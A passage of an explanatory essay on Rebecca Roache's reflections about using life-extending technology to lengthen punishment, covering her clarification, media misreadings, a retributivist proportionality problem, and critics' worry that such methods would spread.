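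In *The future of punishment*, Roache answered that she endorsed none of these methods and had wanted to examine the ethics before anyone developed them. When a reader pointed out that her first post had sounded like advocacy, she agreed that it was more emotional than her usual writing. Four years later, The Next Web's *Life-extending tech will force us to rethink punishment* (2018) still described her as arguing that such technology could make prisons more efficient.

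Roache's clarification also raises a problem for retributivists, because if punishment must match the crime, rules against inhumane treatment prevent the state from giving people who torture children what they deserve. A retributivist who takes proportionality seriously may therefore welcome technology that makes a punishment more severe while keeping it within the rules. Proportionality, which should restrain officials, would then give them a reason to punish more harshly. Roache said that she had no wish to do this herself, but suspected that somebody would eventually argue for it.

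Her proposals concerned a handful of the worst criminals. *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013), a response on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longer lives, predicted that they would be applied more widely. It argued that methods states create for the worst offenders soon reach everyone who lacks the money or influence to avoid them. The site presents this as a general view of state justice rather than a finding, though the American habitual-offender laws that sent thieves to prison for life are a similar case.

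Punishments could even grow longer without anyone deciding that they should. One of Roache's readers pointed out that some people are already serving sentences of hundreds of years, which judges imposed knowing that the prisoners would die first. If treatments against ageing became common, and courts came to see access to them as a human right, those prisoners might live to serve their full terms, even if the judges had meant to imprison them only until they died at seventy or eighty.
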